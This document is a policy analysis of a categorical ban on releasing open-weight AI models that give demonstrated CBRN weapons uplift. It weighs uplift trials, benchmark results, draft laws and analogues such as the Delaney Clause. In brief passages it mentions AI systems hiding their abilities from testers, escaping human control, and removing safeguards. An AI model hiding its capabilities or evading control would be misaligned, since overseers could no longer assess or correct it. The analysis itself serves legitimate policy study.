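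Amazon responded to the radiological finding by retraining the model and updating its content filter, and the model then passed a second test. For an open-weight model, a pass that relied on the filter would be weak evidence of safety, because users could run the weights without the filter.

### Three test cases

A workable definition of demonstrated CBRN uplift might require a controlled trial of the model after researchers have altered it as a capable misuser might. The trial would have to show that people with some scientific training were more likely to complete a mass-casualty weapon with the model's help than with the internet alone, by at least a stated number of percentage points. In practice, researchers would have to estimate this difference from plans and harmless laboratory tasks.

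A chemistry textbook would not count as dangerous under this definition. It might help someone who had no other source of information, but people with internet access can find the same material elsewhere. For the same reason, a model is not dangerous just because it knows chemistry. But a model can also answer questions and correct mistakes, and the trial would show whether this made a difference.

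A model that designs vaccines is harder to classify. NTIA distinguishes such biological design tools, which can produce new information, from language models, which mostly spread what is already known. A novice would probably gain nothing from the tool alone, so the definition would allow its release. That is the right result for most such tools, but the definition would also allow one that helped trained scientists design a more dangerous virus. If the law counted uplift to scientists as well, it might ban a tool used mainly to save lives, because a categorical ban leaves no room to weigh the benefits. A separate threshold for scientists, based on specific weapons tasks rather than general skill in biology, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Researchers would also need to test the tool together with a language model that could operate it for a novice.

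The definition would ban a model that gave substantial uplift over the internet even if it was no better than one already public, in which case the ban would prevent little harm. An exception for models that add nothing would fix this, provided that researchers altered both models before comparing them. But a trial that could reliably tell a success rate of 1 per cent from one of 1.4 per cent would need more than 11,000 people in each group. In practice, the exception would cover any model that was not measurably better, so a series of slightly better models could qualify one after another. A cap on total uplift over the internet would stop this, but once a published model had passed the cap, the law would again ban equally capable models that added almost nothing.

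## What tests of biological and chemical uplift have found

Leading AI models outscore specialists on written tests of practical biology. But in a large laboratory trial in 2025, novices who could use such models completed the central tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. There is less evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most trials with human participants have used closed models.

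### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that gave 153 people the use of a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology or related subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers.

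Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus, using harmless stand-ins. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, but neither had authority over its design.

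The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

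The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this pooled analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned ones, so it deserves less weight. On these figures, AI probably helped a little, but it may have made no difference or more than doubled the chance of success.

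The participants' records suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers in a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

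### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when the work was entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models from the first half of 2025. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available.

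The small number of participants is a weakness here too. Ten people with no scientific background answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. This allowed each person's results with AI to be compared with their own results without it, but ten people cannot represent novices in general. Some had also tested or prompted models before, which may have made them better than most at getting useful answers. A few found questions from two of the public tests online, so the researchers cut one of those tests short.

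Even so, the effect is too large to dismiss. It also understates the models' capabilities, because models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### Written attack plans

In several trials, people have been asked to plan an attack, which involves more than answering questions but no laboratory work. The research organisation RAND ran an early trial with 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues report that teams with AI did not produce significantly more workable plans than teams with only the internet. The result has little bearing on current models because those tested are now so old.

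In Anthropic's small trial on acquiring biological weapons, Opus 4 improved people's results about 2.5-fold, and the smaller Sonnet 4 improved them 1.7-fold. According to Zhang and colleagues, these results contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. But each group had so few people that one or two unusually able participants could have changed the result considerably.

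Amazon's trial, whose framework the previous section described, is much larger, with roughly 120 to 140 people in each of the four CBRN fields. It compared an unreleased Amazon model with the internet. Most participants planned for a lone attacker with $7,500, while the nuclear group planned for a smuggler with $75,000. The table shows how often experts judged the model's instruction to be at least expert-level, whether the model made plans materially better, and how likely the experts thought a plan made with AI was to deliver the weapon. Where groups of experts gave different estimates, it shows the lowest.

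| Field | Expert-level instruction | Material uplift | Chance of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | 11% |
| Biological | 19% | No | 7% |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | 23% |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | 8% |

Biology, the field that worries people most, showed the least uplift. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's result, but the two companies used different models, participants and scoring methods. Anthropic's small groups may also have exaggerated the effect. Together, the two trials leave it uncertain whether 2025 models made novices much better at planning a biological attack.

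For chemical weapons, Gupta and colleagues found no improvement in the science of the plans. When people used the model to revise a plan they had already written, the practical side improved by nearly enough to count as material. In at least one field, the model had statistically significant but opposite effects on new plans and revised plans, so a trial that tested only one type could have misled the researchers.

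The radiological finding is the clearest evidence of CBRN uplift from a large trial. It came mainly from people who used the model to write a plan from scratch and produced technically better plans. But it rests on one trial of one model. The nuclear evidence is weaker still because it concerns smuggling, not bomb-making. In all four fields, nobody knows how often the experts' estimates would have been right.

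### Tests of expert knowledge

The best-known test of knowledge in this field, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical laboratory problems. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which the leading model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions within the experts' own specialities.

Open-weight models now do well on such tests too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, a new open model from the American developer Reflection, with 12 other open models. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio supplied the biology tests and most of the expert scores. The chemistry test is public and has no expert score.

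| Subject | Questions | Experts | Kimi K3 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | Below 33% | 59.3% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| Advanced biology | 96 | Below 14% | 47.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology | 107 | 21.1% | 50.5% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Work with human pathogens | 100 | Below 31% | 60% | Beam, 61% |
| Chemistry relevant to weapons | 408 | No figure | 77% | GLM-5.3, 78.2% |

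The experts' scores look low partly because the scoring is strict. In three of the biology tests, each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Experts in the earlier study by Zhang et al. had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not use AI or ask colleagues.

All 13 open models beat the expert score on the pathogen test, including gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025. The top five scores were within one percentage point of each other. Beam came first, although it ranked only eighth in both molecular biology and advanced biology. The test therefore shows that open models know a great deal about laboratory work with pathogens, but it is little use for deciding which model is most dangerous.

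Reflection was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that Beam was no more dangerous than its rivals. It also left out the virology questions that include images, which make up more than half of the full test. The chemistry scores are harder to interpret. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 per cent, and without an expert figure it is unclear how impressive 78 per cent is. The test's designers also excluded the most sensitive information. The test shows that open models can correctly answer many relevant chemistry questions, which is far from showing that they help people make chemical weapons.

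### Why high scores and modest results can both be right

Success in a laboratory depends on tacit skills as well as correct answers. People learn these skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination or recognising unhealthy cells, by watching and practising. Written advice conveys them poorly, which may be why participants found videos so useful.

In an invented example, a novice finds correct instructions for a task 30 per cent of the time with the internet alone and 90 per cent of the time with a model, but has the skill to carry them out only 5 per cent of the time in either case. The model therefore triples both the novice's score on a written test and the chance of success in the laboratory, which rises from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. The written test would show this effect, but researchers running a laboratory trial with 75 people in each group would expect about one success without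 the model and three with it, and could not tell that difference from chance.

Novices may also fail to get information that a model can provide. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write the test questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone than with a novice, which supports this explanation. This gap may shrink as people get more practice with AI, or as models get better at asking users what they have tried.

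#### How a trial differs from an attack

The laboratory trial was in some ways much easier than a real attack. Participants had equipment and supplies, did not have to hide what they were doing, and worked on separate tasks that they never had to combine. An attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up somewhere to work, avoid attention and find a way to use the weapon. A model might help with some of these steps, but the trial did not measure that.

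In other ways, the trial was harder than a real attempt. Participants worked four hours a day, could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker could spend a year on the work, pay for training or recruit someone with experience. The comparison between the groups is therefore more informative than their success rates of 5 or 6 per cent, which do not estimate how often a real attempt would succeed.

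Average results can also hide large gains by a few participants. A model that does nothing for nine novices in ten but greatly helps the tenth could be dangerous, because one capable attacker may be enough. Small trials are especially bad at detecting this pattern, because researchers cannot tell whether the few participants who did well were helped by the model or were already talented.

#### Models that have been overtaken

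Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and developers had released stronger models by then. The researchers warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Participants mostly used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, because GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks of the trial.

Whether newer models would have helped the novices more depends on what was holding them back. Better models may well correct the mistakes that earlier ones made about DNA. In a computer-based DNA design test in 2026, 11 of the 13 open models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* solved all ten problems in at least one of three attempts. That test was small and involved no laboratory work, but it suggests that such mistakes are becoming less of an obstacle. Better written answers may do little, however, to fix clumsy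 technique. The modest result from 2025 should therefore carry less weight as models improve, but high test scores alone do not show that novices can now succeed.

### Evidence on open-weight models

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 are the main published example of worst-case testing. On one measure of practical biology, gpt-oss came within 1.2 points of OpenAI's closed model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models on that measure were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. OpenAI judged that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology.

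These tests are more relevant to open release than most, because OpenAI accounted for how a misuser could alter the weights. But they measured the model's answers, not what people achieved with them. The laboratory trial provides some indirect evidence on that, because its participants could use o3, which was stronger than the altered gpt-oss, and they gained at most a modest advantage. Gpt-oss would probably not have helped them more.

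Governments have published little about biological uplift from the open models of 2026. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 for hacking ability. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on advanced problems in physics, chemistry and biology, which measure scientific reasoning rather than help with weapons. CAISI's biology questions for GLM-5.2 measured whether the model would answer, but not whether the answers were right. Governments may know more than they publish, since detailed results could help people misuse the models.

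Official methods for measuring uplift are still at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has issued a draft guide to evaluating uplift and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Outside government, SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 compares models with one another but does not show how much any of them helps a person.

#### A trial with two open models

Reflection tested open models on people before it released Beam in November 2026. It recruited 20 people with no scientific background and gave Beam to ten and Kimi K3 to the other ten. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model. An expert scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

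The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because nobody worked without a model. It also cannot show that Kimi K3 is more helpful than Beam, since the whole difference could come from one unusually able participant.

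Most complete beginners with a strong open model and five hours did not produce a plan that earned any credit. People with some training, more time or internet access might do much better.

Beam's refusals may also have lowered scores in the trial. In Reflection's separate run of the BioTIER test, Beam refused 64.6 per cent of dangerous biology requests, while Kimi K3 and nine other open models each refused less than 36 per cent. If so, the trial underestimates how much Beam could help someone who removed its refusals in order to misuse it.

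Reflection rated Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam adds no material risk beyond that of comparable open models. Because this baseline changes as those models change, Beam could receive the rating even if it and all of them were dangerous.

#### What can be inferred for the models of 2026

None of these trials shows that an open-weight model gives people CBRN uplift beyond what the internet alone provides. Most used closed models, and Reflection's trial had no group without AI. The trials also do not show that open models are safe, because none compared people using a leading open model with people who had only the internet.

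Trials of closed models are still the best available guide to how much help open models give. Open models trail closed ones by only months, so by the spring of 2026 they had probably caught up with most of the models that Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested. People who own or rent the hardware can probably now get the same help from open weights that those models gave in 2025, which was a large improvement in answering biology questions and a small, uncertain one in laboratory work. The best open models of late 2026 are stronger still and may help more, but on this evidence a law requiring proof from a controlled trial would not have stopped the release of any of them.

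## The argument for a categorical ban, premise by premise

A categorical ban on releasing models with demonstrated CBRN uplift would allow no exception for an unusually useful model. Legislators and campaigners have proposed several rules that sound similar, but most either depend on a condition other than demonstrated uplift or allow benefits to be weighed against risks.

### Rules that resemble a categorical ban

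| Rule | What it forbids | Can benefits justify a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical ban | Publishing any model with demonstrated CBRN uplift | No |
| Threshold | Nothing by itself, since it only sets the level at which some duty begins | Depends on the duty |
| Licence | Publishing without official permission | Yes, if officials may consider them |
| Moratorium | Publishing before a set date or event | Not until it ends |
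| Ban on open weights as such | Publishing any model, dangerous or not | No |

A categorical ban needs a threshold to trigger it, but a threshold can also trigger something milder, such as extra testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US bill, is closer to a licence than to a ban, because its prohibition depends on whether the developer complies. It treats open-source release as a form of deployment, and according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of the largest models could not deploy them without taking part in a federal evaluation programme.

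Other proposals would let officials stop particular models. Senate negotiators discussed a power to block the release of unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, the planned SAFE AI Act includes emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). California's governor has proposed an emergency shutdown power and a cap on AI systems that improve themselves (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). For open-weight models, officials would have to use any such power before the weights are published.

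A ban on all open-weight models would cover harmless ones too, and few people defend one consistently. *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated*, an opinion piece by andreslanzos, begins by calling for a ban and ends by asking for licensed access. Some critics think strict conditions would amount to a ban. When Anthropic denied wanting to ban open-weight models and asked for mandatory testing instead, Masnick (2026) replied in a headline that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good".

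### Who has proposed a ban on dangerous releases

No enacted law categorically bans releasing models with demonstrated CBRN uplift. Recent US state laws, and a House draft that largely follows them, require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A developer can meet these requirements and still release a dangerous model.

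One of the closest proposals is in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* by Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University. He calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but wants "a ban on dangerous AI models that have failed their assessments". His ban would cover both open and closed models, and dangers other than weapons. He asks companies to reduce risks to "acceptable levels", and whoever decides what is acceptable might well weigh a model's benefits.

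The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on 4 December 2026, requires independent tests before anyone uses or deploys dangerous AI systems and "bans the most dangerous ones outright", according to the campaign group behind it. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. That ban is categorical, but it depends on how capable a system is, regardless of who holds the weights.

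The clearest statement of a ban based on CBRN uplift is in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Under the policy he describes, companies would promise never to publish the weights of models that substantially help amateurs make CBRN weapons. He includes it in a list of policies that he thinks people should not advocate. A legal ban would make the promise mandatory.

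### The argument

Supporters of restriction usually make the following points separately. Together they form an argument for a categorical ban:

1. A mass-casualty CBRN attack is a harm that no benefit offsets.
2. Demonstrated uplift raises the probability of such an attack appreciably.
3. A developer cannot undo publication or limit it to safe users.
4. People can get most of the legitimate benefits in another way.
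5. Anyone weighing releases case by case will err towards release, because of commercial pressure and uncertainty.

The law should therefore forbid release outright, without weighing benefits against risks in each case. The first four premises, if true, show only that a careful decision-maker would refuse to release such a model. The fifth is the reason not to let anyone make that decision, so the case for a categorical ban rather than strict review depends mostly on it.

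### Whether any benefit could offset a mass-casualty attack

Taken literally, the first premise is too strong. If no benefit could justify even a tiny increase in the chance of mass death, governments would have to close virology laboratories and chemical plants. The premise would also rule out withholding a model that might have helped stop an epidemic. It would then rule out both publishing and withholding the same model, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

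A more modest version is easier to defend. It holds that releasing a model's weights adds too little benefit over offering the same model as a hosted service to justify an appreciable increase in the chance of catastrophe. Supporters can add that the people who would die have not agreed to the risk and may gain little from the release. But this version requires weighing the added benefit against the added risk, so supporters need some estimate of both.

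Greenblatt estimated that publishing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world in which nobody publishes such models and closed models have good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by his figures killed about 30 million people. He thought such open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like that by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

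An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so his total requires an increase of about 0.33 points or some pandemics much deadlier than Covid-19. He called the estimate quite uncertain, because it depends heavily on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publication would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent more than a closed release of the same model would, and he doubted that it would.

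Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that releasing these models would probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance that AI systems will take control from humanity at roughly 30 per cent, and expects perhaps 20 per cent of people to die from that and other AI-related causes. He thinks open weights reduce these risks by helping safety researchers outside the big companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

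The world has about 8.2 billion people, so lowering the expected share killed by 0.0012 percentage points would save about 100,000 lives. If open weights lowered that share by more than this for each year in which they caused that many deaths, they would save more lives than they took. Nobody can measure such a small effect, or even be sure of its direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably harmful. If that harm slightly outweighed the benefit to safety research, the same calculation would count against release.

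The benefit to safety research is doubtful. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large open models and worked mainly with much smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that further open models might not matter. He would not campaign for releases that he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. But he also thinks people worried mainly about AI takeover should not campaign against them, partly because open models are popular and a fight over them would be politically damaging.

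He expects the balance to change as models improve, with open weights probably becoming harmful overall once models can make progress in AI algorithms about 1.5 times as fast, or can copy and sustain themselves without human help. He is less certain about models that greatly speed up research on new biological weapons, but thinks publishing them would probably be harmful too. His essay therefore gives little support to releasing models much more capable than those he had in mind in 2025.

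### From uplift to attacks

How much uplift raises the chance of an attack depends on how many people would seriously try and on obstacles the tests leave out. Some scientists think those obstacles remain large. The Nobel laureate Jennifer Doudna said in a June interview that biology is still complex and that she does not see chatbots producing genuinely new ideas, according to Legis1. Her doubt about chatbots applies mainly to new weapons, because an amateur trying to copy a known pathogen needs reliable instruction more than originality.

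The other uncertainty is motive. Another of Greenblatt's readers pointed out that terrorists could already do enormous damage by simpler means, yet we don't see attacks designed to do as much damage as possible. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but replied that a small number of slightly competent attempts would be enough for his estimate. If a model adds two percentage points to the chance that a serious attempt starts a pandemic, one such attempt every 20 years would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points.

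The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a paper on American policy options for open models and biological risk, argues that lack of expertise used to hold attackers back. The sect behind the Tokyo sarin attack had money and motive when it tried to weaponise anthrax in 1993, but failed because it lacked the expertise. The paper also cites an illegal biological laboratory that police and the FBI found in a Las Vegas house in January 2026. The person who ran it had also run one in California, discovered three years earlier. This shows that such laboratories can escape notice for years, but not that anyone there was planning an attack.

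The second premise is therefore plausible for contagious biological weapons, because even a rare success could kill millions. It is weaker for other CBRN weapons, including radiological weapons, the only kind for which Amazon's large trial found material uplift.

### Safe users and other ways to get the benefits

Closed models also reach unsafe users. MacCarthy points out that people can remove a closed model's safety features by fine-tuning it or distilling it into another model. He also thinks critics exaggerate how freely outlawed weights would circulate. Users would have to get them from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He compares the objection that only bad actors would get banned models to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He argues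 that governments have banned guns anyway, and that doing so has made people safer.

He is probably right about most companies and casual users, but not about people who already had copies and their own hardware. The argument is also awkward for supporters of a ban on release, because the third premise weakens as the law gets better at suppressing published weights. If takedowns worked well, regulators could wait for evidence of harm before acting.

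A developer may also be able to make a model safer before publishing it. Amodei argued in Anthropic's July statement that testing should determine whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. A ban on demonstrated uplift could allow for such changes if it applied to the version the developer meant to publish. The developer could then filter the training data and release the model if worst-case testing found no uplift. Greenblatt guessed that filtering or unlearning might cut the risk from open models to a half or a third.

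The fourth premise is true of everyday uses such as writing and coding, but less true of safety research that depends on altering a model or examining its internals. Greenblatt says that the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. Whether the premise holds therefore depends partly on what the law requires. If it required developers to give qualified outsiders access to the withheld model, a ban would sacrifice far fewer benefits, though it would still sacrifice some.

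### Whether weighing errs towards release

Companies currently make most release decisions themselves, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that they have no shared standards to guide them. The paper gives the example of Meta, which published its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. It adds that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

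This makes a mistaken release likely even if most developers are careful. Suppose ten developers have similar models that would do more harm than good if published, and each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 65 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise whenever several people can each take an irreversible step alone, even if none of them is greedy or careless.

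Many critics think the companies are untrustworthy. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". It wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. The coalition's evidence was mostly about AI systems escaping human control and companies failing to disclose it, so it applies only indirectly to decisions to publish weights.

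All of this is a good reason to take the decision away from developers, but a regulator could make it instead, and a regulator would not obviously err towards release. Officials who approve a drug that kills patients are likely to be blamed, while few people notice the deaths caused by a delay. An official responsible for AI might refuse useful models for the same reason.

Supporters of a ban can reply that companies influence regulators too. MacCarthy reports that the Trump administration's voluntary review programme apparently excludes open-weight models, and attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association. The rules for weighing harms can also favour one side. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would have to consider how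 blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of allowing the release. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise another part of the bill and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

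These examples show that official review can be biased towards release, but not that it always will be. Legislators could, for instance, require a court to consider both kinds of harm. Legislators would also face lobbying when writing a categorical ban, although companies could not then lobby for an exception for each new model.

### When a fixed rule does better than weighing

A fixed rule will ban some beneficial models and allow some harmful ones because its condition does not perfectly separate the two, while a regulator who weighs each case will misjudge some of them. Which approach is better depends on how often each leads to mistakes and how serious the mistakes are.

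Suppose 20 models meet the condition for a ban. Publishing a harmful one would do a net harm of 50, and publishing a beneficial one would bring a net gain of 40. A categorical ban prevents all the harm but also all the gains. A regulator who judges each model separately will mistakenly allow some harmful models and block some beneficial ones. The table compares the expected loss from these mistakes, assuming the regulator is equally likely to misjudge either kind of model.

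| Models that meet the condition | Categorical ban | Weighing, 5% mistaken | Weighing, 20% mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 harmful, 2 beneficial | 80 | 49 | 196 |
| 10 harmful, 10 beneficial | 400 | 45 | 180 |

In the first row, the ban does better than weighing if the regulator misjudges more than about 8 per cent of models, and in the second, only if it misjudges more than 44 per cent. So a categorical ban makes most sense when nearly all the models that meet its condition would fail a careful review anyway.

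Very large harms change this. If the harm from a harmful release were 5,000 instead of 50, the ban would be better in the second row whenever the regulator misjudged more than about 0.8 per cent of models. The ban would then be worthwhile even though half of the models it blocked were beneficial. This is the most useful form of the first premise because it still gives some weight to benefits. But it assumes that the expected harm from each harmful release is that large, and for most models with some measured uplift nobody knows whether it is.

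Under a fixed rule, developers would also know before training a model that dangerous knowledge could prevent its release, so they could filter the training data from the start. But a regulator who weighs each case can respond to things the legislators did not foresee, such as a new vaccine that makes a model's dangerous knowledge much less useful.

### Faults in the rule and how to repair them

#### Small effects

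If the law forbids release after any demonstrated uplift, even a tiny effect would trigger the ban. Legislators could avoid this by requiring a minimum effect, such as an increase of two percentage points in the estimated success rate compared with using the internet alone. The ban would still be categorical, because legislators would weigh the benefits of release when they set the minimum, and nobody would weigh them again for a model that met it.

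The limit has to specify how likely the harm is as well as how large. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would allow the government to block a model found to pose a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. These figures set only the size of the harm, so a ban based on them alone could cover a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing such harm.

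#### Developers who avoid testing

A ban on demonstrated uplift gives developers a reason not to look for it. Suppose releasing a model is worth 100 to its developer, a proper trial costs 5, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the trial will find enough uplift to trigger the ban. A developer that runs the trial can expect to net 65, while one that skips it gets 100. The ban would therefore reward less careful developers, and the public would learn less about the risks than it would without one.

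Legislators could keep the ban categorical but make testing compulsory, forbidding the release of any model that had not passed as well as any with known uplift. The regulator would also have to choose or supervise the testers, because otherwise a developer could get around the ban by hiring a lax one. Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

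Even an honest tester can miss uplift, for example if an AI system hides its abilities. Legislators could respond by banning any model for which the developer cannot rule out uplift. Developers would then have a strong reason to test thoroughly, but the ban would no longer depend on demonstrated uplift.

#### Releases that add nothing

The ban could exempt models no more dangerous than those already public and still be categorical, provided testers compared only the models' dangers, not their benefits. But the exemption would let small increases in danger add up, and once the least careful developer published a dangerous model, other companies could release equally dangerous ones.

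Someone might support a ban without this exemption to set a precedent before more dangerous models arrive. Greenblatt is not persuaded, because campaigners would have to win a large political fight over releases that may do little harm, or even some good. One of his readers thought it was still worth having some people object early, so that the public would take them seriously if something later went wrong.

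The table shows which changes would leave the ban categorical. The last two would help beneficial models but would bring back case-by-case weighing.

| Change | Still categorical? |
|---|---|
| Minimum uplift in percentage points | Yes |
| Compulsory independent testing | Yes |
| Ban unless the developer rules out uplift | Yes, but the condition is no longer demonstrated uplift |
| Exemption for models no more dangerous than public ones | Yes, if it depends only on test results |
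| Expiry date | Until it expires |
| Waiver for unusually beneficial models | No |
| Court or agency balances harms and benefits | No |

### Earlier rules for dangerous products and research

#### The Delaney Clause

The US Congress passed the Delaney Clause in 1958. It forbids regulators to treat a food additive as safe if appropriate tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk and however useful the additive. The clause closely resembles a ban on demonstrated uplift, because in both cases a test result triggers the prohibition and nobody weighs the benefits.

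The clause became harder to apply as tests improved. Chemists in the 1950s could usually detect substances at a few parts per million, but within a few decades they could detect some at parts per billion or less. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the clause's version for colourings allowed no exception for trivial risks. Regulators had estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one of the dyes in that case, Orange No. 17, at no more than one in 19 billion.

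Congress stepped in when the results seemed unreasonable. In 1977, after studies found tumours in rats, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed banning saccharin. Congress blocked the ban that year and required a warning label instead. In 1996 it exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a reasonable certainty that they would cause no harm. The clause still applies to food additives and colourings, and in January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3. The dye had caused cancer in male rats through a mechanism the FDA said does not occur in humans.

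A ban on any statistically significant uplift would have the same problem. Larger trials can detect smaller effects, so as trials grew, the law would cover more models even if the models had not become more dangerous. A minimum effect size would prevent this, provided the law based it on the danger and not on what current trials could detect.

American food law also shows how to discourage companies from avoiding tests. A manufacturer generally has to show that a new additive is safe before selling it, so it gains nothing by leaving the risks untested. But the law exempts ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe, and companies can decide for themselves that an ingredient qualifies. A compulsory testing rule for AI would have a similar weakness if developers could decide that a model was not capable enough to need testing.

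#### The Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, promise never to develop or keep biological weapons under any circumstances. But they may keep a dangerous pathogen if its type and quantity are justified by protective or other peaceful purposes, such as making a vaccine. The ban on weapons can therefore be absolute without banning much of medicine.

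A rule based on purpose would not work well for publishing weights. A developer may publish a model for good reasons, but each person who downloads it has their own purpose, which the developer can neither know nor control. A ban on demonstrated uplift avoids this problem because it depends on what the model can do, but it would also block the release of models that nearly everyone would use for good. The convention was written to avoid that kind of overreach with pathogens.

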